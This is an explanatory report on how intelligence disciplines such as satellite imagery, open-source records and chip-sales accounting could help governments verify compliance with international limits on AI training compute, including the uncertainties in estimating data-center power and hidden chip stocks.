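# Intelligence Disciplines and the Verification of AI Training Runs by Governments

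## The intelligence disciplines and what a government would need to verify

Intelligence services sort what they collect by its source. A spy's report, an intercepted telephone call and a satellite photograph may all concern the same missile base, but people with different training and equipment gather them, so each belongs to a different branch, called an intelligence discipline or "INT". The disciplines took their present shape during the Cold War, largely around weapons. In recent years, researchers have proposed international agreements to cap the size of AI training runs, the computations that produce AI models. A state that signed one would need a way to check whether the other signatories were complying. It is unclear how much of that work fits into the existing disciplines.

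### Five disciplines, and why the list varies

Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people. In 1961 and 1962 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, secretly passed documents on Soviet missiles to the British and American services. But people who work openly, such as military attachés and debriefers, collect most HUMINT, according to *What is Intelligence?*, a public overview from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies.

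Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted signals. *The Ints and Outs of Intelligence* (Nelson, 1996) separates communications, which are words, from wordless emissions such as radar pulses. A further branch covers telemetry, the measurements that a missile in flight radios back to its engineers. American listening posts recorded telemetry from Soviet missile tests throughout the later Cold War.

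Imagery intelligence (IMINT) comes from pictures taken by camera or radar. Photographs from an American U-2 aircraft revealed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from material that anyone can read or buy. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, describes how the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, discovered a North Korean missile factory without access to government secrets. Technical intelligence (TECHINT) comes from taking foreign equipment apart. When the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected to Japan in a MiG-25 fighter in 1976, American and Japanese specialists dismantled the aircraft before sending it home.

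Analysts then combine the reports into one judgment, which they call all-source analysis, on the principle that no single source deserves trust by itself.

These five are a convention, and official lists differ from it and from one another. The U.S. Army's *Echelons Above Corps Battlefield Technical Intelligence*, a chapter of a field manual, lists TECHINT as one of five disciplines. The FBI's *INTs*, a web page from the 2000s, also lists five, but has measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT) in place of TECHINT. MASINT identifies a target by physical traits that instruments can measure, such as its heat, sound or the chemicals it gives off. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists HUMINT, SIGINT, IMINT, OSINT, MASINT and geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), but not TECHINT.

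Clark, a former senior CIA analyst, explains in *Perspectives on Intelligence Collection* (2013) that the American list of intelligence disciplines follows the American organization chart. One agency manages signals and another manages imagery. Each argues for its own budget every year, and a new name ending in "-INT" can help. Clark's example of a name that arguably doesn't describe a kind of collection is GEOINT. It combines imagery with map data, which may come from open sources, intercepts or people, so no collection system collects GEOINT itself.

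Cyber collection is harder to assign to a single discipline, and it matters more for AI. An intruder who copies a distant computer's hard drive has not intercepted a transmission. Signals agencies coined the phrase "SIGINT at rest" to claim this work for themselves. Others, as Clark recounts, prefer to treat it as an extension of human intelligence, particularly where an agent copies files from a machine that never connects to the internet. The records of a training run are files of this kind. Financial intelligence is also hard to classify, since a payment record may reach an analyst through a public filing, an informant or an intercept. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements, two of which use financial intelligence to trace newly made chips to their buyers.

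TECHINT has two meanings. In the narrow sense, which the Army uses, it is the study of foreign equipment in one's physical possession. Aftergood (2006), in *DoD Manual on Technical Intelligence*, reports the same usage across the American armed services, which also includes the study of captured documents. In the broad sense, TECHINT covers nearly everything that machines collect. An encyclopedia entry, *Technical Intelligence*, bases its definition on imagery, signals and MASINT, and Crosston and Valli (2017), in *An Intelligence Civil War*, contrast TECHINT with HUMINT as if the two made up the whole field.

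The rest of this report uses TECHINT in its narrow sense, so examining a dismantled server is TECHINT, while taking a heat reading from outside the building is MASINT. IMINT means the pictures themselves, without the maps and other data that GEOINT adds. Cyber intrusion is grouped with signals intelligence because no other discipline fits it better. Some overlap remains however the disciplines are defined. For example, a satellite photograph from a commercial supplier is imagery because of what it shows, but it is also open-source material because of how it is obtained.

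### What a training run consists of

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Training starts with numbers that are close to random. It then runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly, repeating these steps an enormous number of times. Each step is ordinary multiplication and addition, but there is so much of it that developers spread the work over thousands of specialized chips that constantly exchange results. The chips sit in racks in a data center, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. "Compute" means computing power, or the chips that supply it.

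One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures how fast hardware performs these operations. Analysts commonly express amounts of hardware in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022 and is no longer the newest. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 (one quadrillion) operations per second in a number format common in training.

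Koopmanschap and Barten estimate electricity use with the rule of thumb that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip including its share of the server. The rule fits H100s, but newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A building full of them can provide the same computing power with less electricity, which makes it harder to find by its power consumption.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which contain numerical limits. The strict limit, above which a training run is forbidden, is 10^24 FLOP in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in the separate proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts these limits, which span a factor of a thousand, into training time, assuming the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, which is plausible for a well-run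 training job.

| Strict limit on one run | Proposed by | Time to reach it on 1,000 H100s (1 MW) | On 10,000 (10 MW) | On 100,000 (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The compute limit largely determines what a monitoring state has to look for. Exceeding a limit of 10^27 FLOP in a useful amount of time requires a very large facility, but a thousand chips can exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

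Some of the proposals also limit computing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten record strict ceilings of 10^19 FLOP/s from Miotti and colleagues and 10^20 from Aguirre, which correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. Both proposals would require licences starting at a hundredth of those speeds. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which is two standard servers. One practical advantage of a speed ceiling is that an inspector can estimate speed from the hardware. A run's total FLOP also depends on how long the chips worked on it, which an inspector can't learn by counting them.

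### Four questions

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, gives the usual reasons for monitoring chips even though people's concern is with the models. Even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. By then, the computing used for leading models had also doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

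The board lists several things a verification system might check, including location, computing capacity, training practices and the industry in which a system is used. To test the intelligence disciplines, this section simplifies the problem to four questions.

A government would need to know where the chips are. Under an agreement, some would be declared compute, which the state has reported, and any others would be undeclared. Most inspection methods work only if inspectors already know a site's location. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if nobody can find the hidden sites, the agreement covers only the computing power that its members choose to show.

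A government would need to know how many chips a site has, and of what type, because these set an upper limit on the training the site could have done in a given period. The actual amount may be lower, since the chips may have stood idle. The count also depends on which chips are included. Koopmanschap and Barten count only specialized AI accelerators, though they don't rule out that consumer graphics cards could be used for a violation.

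A government would need to verify the workload, meaning what the chips are running. The same chips can train a model in March and answer customers' questions in April, and the building looks the same from the road. Most of the proposed limits apply to training, so a state could know a data center's exact location and size and still be unable to tell whether the data center had broken the rule.

*Who is running it, and for what purpose?* The owner of a data center often rents it out, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can escape some controls by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. The chips may then be in one country and the responsible party in another. Purpose matters when a rule makes exceptions, and when a government must decide whether it has found a clerical error or a secret program.

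Clark's distinction between literal and non-literal sources suggests where each discipline will do well. Literal sources, such as speech and documents, are in human language and can reveal intent. Non-literal sources are measurements, such as infrared images and radar recordings, and usually can't reveal intent. A government would therefore rely mostly on measurements to verify location and number, and on literal sources to learn purpose. The workload falls between these cases because it is a physical process whose outward signs may look much like those of other computing.

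Literal sources carry their own risk because people lie, and a lie may be meant for someone other than the intelligence service that collects it. Clark recounts that in the Second World War, General Rommel told Berlin his forces were short of supplies when they were not. The British intercepted the messages, believed them and attacked.

### Learning something and judging compliance

Answers to all four questions would still be intelligence, and verification is a further step. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the U.S. Congress, defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* similarly distinguishes monitoring, which gathers the data, from verification, which is a judgment at the political level. When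 a U.S. president submits a treaty to the Senate, the State Department prepares the formal assessment of verification and the intelligence agencies write a separate one on monitoring, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The UN board uses "verification" more loosely, to mean any ability to attest to what another party has done. The stricter arms control meaning applies below.

The two activities also require different facts. An intelligence service would like to know everything about a rival's AI program, including how good its models are. A state checking compliance with a cap on training needs to know whether any run exceeded the cap, and much of what its spies collect may be irrelevant to that question.

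Detecting a facility may not settle whether it violates a treaty, as a dispute over a Soviet radar shows. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defense. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes what happened when the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet Union did not deny building it, but said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would include Krasnoyarsk. The dispute over the radar's purpose and the meaning of "periphery" ended only when the Soviet Union admitted the violation. Governments could have a similar dispute over whether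 the work done in a data center counts as "training."

No state expects to detect every violation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has judged verification by whether it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. That standard suits missiles, which take years to deploy in large numbers and remain in place afterwards. It is harder to meet for AI training, because 10,000 chips can exceed the strictest proposed limit in three days and produce a model that is stored as a file. Under a limit that low, a government would probably have to find the chips before the run began to have useful warning.

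The United States and the Soviet Union got most of the information they needed from national technical means, the monitoring systems a state operates itself, such as photographic satellites, radars and electronic listening posts. The phrase was deliberately vague. In remarks republished by the Federation of American Scientists, Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, explained that Moscow would not explicitly agree to anything resembling an infringement of its territory, and that both sides would know what the words meant. The treaties protected these systems from interference but never listed them, which, as Ulrich and colleagues note, left the parties some freedom to choose their methods.

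National technical means therefore span several intelligence disciplines. They include satellite imagery, much of signals intelligence and remote measurement, but not agents or on-site inspections. The Congressional Research Service describes them as systems that work from outside the other country's territory. That description covers a satellite over a data center but not spyware inside the data center's network, although the spyware might provide far better evidence of the workload.

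## Imagery intelligence and the search for data centers

A government can photograph another country's data centers from orbit without asking permission, so imagery is the obvious place for a verifying state to start. Many of the techniques are already public. Since November 2025, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI has published a map of large AI data centers, compiled from commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. By late 2026, the map covered 96 sites whose computers could together draw 15.1 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Intelligence agencies have better satellites, but they would be examining the same visible features, such as roofs and cooling fans.

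### From a photograph to a number of chips

The analyst first needs a location, which usually comes from written sources. In one case from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers had read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

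Next the analyst has to rule out a warehouse or a factory. Modern AI data centers have cooling machinery on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation where power arrives from the grid. Other buildings may have one of these, but the combination is distinctive.

Cooling equipment is also evidence of a data center's size. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling capacity has to increase with the power they draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often knows little about a site's power at first, and that cooling is a good clue to it.

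The analyst then identifies the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans on top (24 on each unit at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas), while a cooling tower has one or a few much larger fans. Confusing the two can cause large errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

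With a picture sharp enough to show 30 centimeters per pixel, the analyst counts the units and their fans and measures the fans' diameter and the floor space each unit takes up. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and the model converts these measurements into cooling capacity. Two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

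Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling equipment removes from lights and power supplies. The second overhead covers everything in the racks besides the AI chips, and for most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI accounts for it by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.74. A 1,000-watt chip therefore accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power, so 100 megawatts (MW) would run about 57,000 of them.

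Photographs do not show the type of chip. Unless a company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from who the owner is and which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents using each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which for an H100 is just under 2 × 10^15 operations per second.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how much depends on that inference. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the site at 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives its estimates and projections for each building.

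| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Every building has the same power, but the third adds almost three times as much computing as the first because Epoch AI assumes newer chips. The assumed chip matters even more for a site in Hebei province, China. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives the site 169 MW but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it assumes the site uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. If Alibaba had installed better chips without disclosing them, the site would have several times as much computing but look the same in a photograph.

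### How wrong the estimate can be

Epoch AI says that actual cooling capacity could be as much as twice or half what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The model did better where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from a known number of chips. Its results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. Epoch AI expects four out of five estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. But it tuned the model partly on those same comparison figures, so errors might be larger for an unfamiliar foreign design.

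The institute could check cooling capacity against ground truth in two cases, one of which was a building at Google's Omaha data center. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model predicted 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow given in a permit document implies almost exactly the same capacity. But the formula would convert that capacity to at least 175 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI lists 79 MW for each building in Omaha. Spare towers may account for some of the gap. The permit confirms the cooling estimate, but estimating IT power from cooling remains less certain.

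To refine its figure for Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, some from its models and some from direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147. The method does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each rack.

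An error of this size would matter in only some disputes. Suppose an agreement set a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, and an analyst estimated a site at 70,000. The true figure could be anywhere from 35,000 to 140,000, so no government could base an accusation on that estimate. But if the site had been declared at 10,000, the analyst could still say with confidence that it was far too large for that declaration.

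### Checking what companies say

Satellite images are most useful for checking a specific claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data center that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. A trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's map did the study, comparing ordinary visible-light images, many of them free, with press releases, permits and statements from the local utility.

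Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a satellite picture from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. Later pictures do not match the company's report on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from April 3 shows bare ground where the eastern part of the building would stand, and pictures from late May and June show the foundations still going in. The metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The company had also promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase, which fits the pictures much better.

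At Colossus, the analyst used the images to estimate power. The utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of them 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW, and the utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW for xAI supported this estimate. The study's clearest case of a broken rule was also at Colossus, where xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

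The photographs of the 35 turbines came from an airplane flown over Memphis to take them. The Federation of American Scientists study argues that a satellite could have done the same job, which is probably true for objects that large. But someone had to suspect xAI first, and the permit gave them a number to compare with the turbine count. Under an AI agreement, a state's declaration of its data centers would serve the same purpose as the permit.

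Images also reveal the most about a building's interior during construction. Before the roof goes on, pictures of the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand, which would give an estimate of capacity that doesn't depend on cooling. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, are too coarse for that but can show when land was cleared.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing industry, were more doubtful. They argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The study acknowledges that chips can't be seen from space and defends only broad estimates of capacity. In its own example, Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

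### Finding a site that nobody has mentioned

All of these analysts knew roughly where to look, but a government worried about cheating would have to search for buildings that have not been publicly announced. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, visible-light images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic.

Epoch AI's record gives some idea of how far a small team can get with a search that relies on public documents. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI's map of data centers began with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. On December 3, 2026, the institute estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the rest is missing by choice, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024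 and gives priority to large ones. Its researchers found some data centers by accident, including unlisted Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, which they noticed while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in the same business park.

Automation might make a true search possible. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every facility in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

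That is encouraging, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many buildings Clymer tested or how often the program mistook something else for a data center. The rate of false alarms could determine whether such a program is useful. If a government ran it on a million large buildings and it wrongly flagged one percent, analysts would have to work through 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. The Federation of American Scientists study describes automated detection as mostly an idea for the future, because data centers are hard to tell from other industrial buildings.

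Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from Clymer's results that satellites can reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but might miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Why small data centers blend in

There is a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten checked manufacturers' reference designs and American building surveys for what cooling a data center needs at each size and what else uses the same equipment.

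| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

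Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones. A large array of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to notice.

A data center a tenth of that size can use air-cooled chillers. The Abilene site also uses them, but it has far too many to be mistaken for a hotel. A 1 MW site needs only a handful, about as many as a supermarket might have. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and can use ordinary air conditioning.

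Drones and aircraft can resolve details of a few centimeters and photograph a building from the side, but they record only its exterior, and a government can close its airspace to them.

The limit also shifts as chips become more efficient, because it depends on heat. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for the fifth building in Omaha, 10 MW would run about 50,000 H100-equivalents in 2028. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips would pass a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six days.

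### Hiding a very large one

Cheating is harder to hide at the largest training scale. Epoch AI argues that operators can hardly hide the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating. Such a site also needs a great deal of land and electricity. Even operators who generate their own power at first almost always connect to the grid eventually, which requires a substation and power lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates satellite detection of data center and power infrastructure construction as highly feasible within a year.

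Data centers are also slow to build. Among the sites that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. In Omaha, land clearing began in November 2021 and the first building opened in April 2024. A training run can finish in weeks, but governments that spot the data center under construction may have a year or more of warning.

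This reply is convincing for agreements that set high compute limits. A 100 MW site, which could perform more than 10^27 FLOP within a year, is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. Better chips will narrow this margin, since at the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028 the same computing would need only about 20 MW. The reply hardly matters for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 1,000 chips are enough to reach it.

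It also assumes that the builder isn't trying very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't rule it out, and they are less confident about 10,000. A state could put the machines underground or inside a factory that already has heavy cooling. It could also put them on the seabed, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites would probably help track construction there too. Or it could avoid large sites, since developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, as Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They recommend pairing satellite and aerial images with inspections of suspect sites.

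### What the pictures leave open

A government that has found a data center and estimated its power still doesn't know whether it is an AI data center. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI from other computing. Cooling depends on how much heat the chips produce and not on what they calculate.

Thermal cameras, which border on MASINT because they measure heat, can show whether a data center's machines are on. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image with 3.5-meter resolution that showed cooling systems and substations operating at one of the largest data centers in the United States. The site, in Rockdale, Texas, belongs to a bitcoin mining company, but an analyst who had only the thermal data could easily have mistaken it for an AI cluster.

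The user is often just as hard to identify. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of the Omaha site, even though Google is publicly known to own it. For a 221 MW campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that ByteDance possibly owns and uses the chips. Rental contracts for a particular building are often secret.

Images don't show how hard a data center's chips are working or what they are computing. Epoch AI reports that data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, and the fans look much the same from above whatever the chips are doing. Analysts usually have to infer even the date a site starts operating. Epoch AI counted the first Omaha building as operational because its roof had been finished for six months and the equipment around it had looked complete for five months. Once a site is finished, there are few visible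 signs of activity. The Federation of American Scientists study names vehicles as the main one, but they show only that staff are present.

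## Open sources and the accounting of chips

Building and equipping a data center creates paperwork, much of it public. The builder needs permission to run diesel generators, the utility has to plan for the extra load, and the company that buys the chips may have to report the spending to its shareholders. These records can supply details that a photograph lacks, such as the owner's name or the type of chip. A different approach is to use suppliers' accounts to count the world's AI chips and work out how many are unaccounted for.

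### What the paperwork contains

Air-quality permits are among the most useful American documents. A data center normally needs one for its backup diesel generators, and the application gives their number and capacity. Operators often size the generators to carry the whole site, so their total capacity is a fair guide to the site's power demand, although the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup than their peak load. According to Epoch AI, applications may also include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. A permit is better evidence of what an owner intends than of what is running today, and plans change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

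Grid operators publicly report some of the large new loads they expect. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported a series of them in 2024, many of them data centers. Such reports give a load's approximate location and its size in megawatts, but no information about chips.

Company filings can also reveal the number and type of chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, disclosed in its 2025 share prospectus that it had added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity during 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 or the closely related H200 draws about 1,454 watts, including its share of the server and network, so the new chips were almost certainly of those types. Suppliers' statements are vaguer. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but has not named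 them.

Job advertisements are weaker evidence. An advertisement for technicians may reveal which town a data center is in, and one for engineers who can scale up model training may suggest that the data center is used for training. But companies hire for many reasons, and a secret state project could recruit privately.

The table sets these records, along with customs data, against the four questions a verifying government has to answer.

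| Record | Where are the chips? | How many, and what type? | What are they running? | Who runs them, and why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and air permits | Address | Power, from the generators | No | Usually the owner |
| Grid connection requests | Approximate area | Power | No | Sometimes the owner |
| Company filings | Sometimes | Totals, occasionally chip types | Rarely | Owner, some large customers |
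| Supplier statements | Rarely | Total sales | No | Large buyers, as a group |
| Job advertisements | Town | No | Hints | Employer |
| Customs and trade data | Country | Value, sometimes units | No | Importer, in detailed records |

The workload column is nearly empty, because no official needs to know what a building is computing in order to approve its generators.

Unlike satellites, documents can expose very small purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. These would fit in seven servers. But Koopmanschap and Barten generally expect smaller facilities to leave fewer traces, since they employ fewer people and attract less attention. Finding a particular site depends on whether someone had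 to file a document about it, and a government could exempt its own secret project from filing.

### Secrecy agreements and the view into China

Even in the United States, developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before telling them which company is behind a project. They may also apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city gave in the following year and disclosed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

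Agreements like these mostly delay disclosure. The building still needs permits and a substation, and anyone can see it going up. A tenant's identity can stay secret for much longer.

Outsiders can learn much less about China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds in their chart of the world's AI computing clusters, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information. Epoch AI warns that permits may not be online in some places, which leaves little evidence of what is planned for a site before construction starts.

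Chinese analysts can read American permits, securities filings and court records remotely, but American analysts have access to far fewer equivalent Chinese records. Under an agreement between the two countries, the United States would therefore need more information from declarations and inspections than China would.

### Produced, minus traced

In chip accounting, an analyst estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and subtracts those with a known owner. The remainder is an upper bound on how many chips an unknown owner could be hiding. The analyst doesn't need to find every building that houses the chips.

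Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data. They trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company, leaving 4.5 million untraced. They call the units chips, but these are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and its ownership estimates in that unit add up to the same 15.7 million. The five largest American cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers, owned 71 percent of the total.

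| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Subtotal traced to a named company | 15.7 million |
| Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 million |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million |
| Total sold | 20.2 million |

Investigators should look for fewer physical chips than a figure in H100-equivalents suggests, because one new chip counts as several H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 chips, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a hidden stock of 1 million H100-equivalents would be 400,000 physical chips.

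Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. However, the subtraction supports only the 4.5 million figure, because the lower one depends on a judgment about how much investigators could trace.

Even the lower figure, a million H100-equivalents, is about the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, the second-largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of in late 2026. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips would reach the loosest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in 29 days. To rule out the 1,000 H100s that could break the strictest limit, the accounts would have to be accurate to 0.005 percent of the total.

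They are nowhere near that accurate. Most of the individual estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "other" category, which had inflated both that category and the total by about a million H100-equivalents. That error was small relative to the total, but as large as the entire remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate is unaccounted for.

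Chips can also be sold without being in use. Epoch AI's best guess is that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming a three-month delay between sale and operation. The other 4 million would have been in transit, in warehouses or awaiting installation, and a backlog of that size could easily hide a deliberate stockpile.

The bound also assumes that known owners are honest. If a government told one of its large cloud companies to set aside 50,000 chips for a secret run, those chips would still appear in the accounts as traced.

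### Why the owner does not give the location

Koopmanschap and Barten could trace 78 percent of the world's AI computing to an owner but could place only 15 percent in identified facilities. The second figure rises to 46 percent with Epoch AI's current map. The gap exists mainly because companies report their purchases as a company-wide total rather than by facility.

Epoch AI estimates that Oracle, for example, bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025. About 250,000 were installed at Abilene by September. The purchase figures don't show where the rest went, and Oracle has data centers in many countries. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership says that, as of early 2026, working out which country the chips are in was beyond the project's scope.

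Chip ownership is also an unreliable guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, barely appear in the accounts. The figures for China likewise omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice American export rules generally allowed in early 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China is using computing power without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would make providers identify their clients.

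### Why anyone can count chips at all

Such a balance is possible for AI chips because they depend on a handful of companies, whereas rifles and ordinary laptops have too many manufacturers. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins each processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that leading chips use, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

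So few companies sell AI chips that their published accounts cover most of the market. Epoch AI can estimate how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its revenue from them by an average price, then check the result against the company's occasional statements about shipments. Components provide another check, because the supply of memory and packaging limits how many chips can be assembled. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components describes estimates of how much of each component the leading chip designers used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025.

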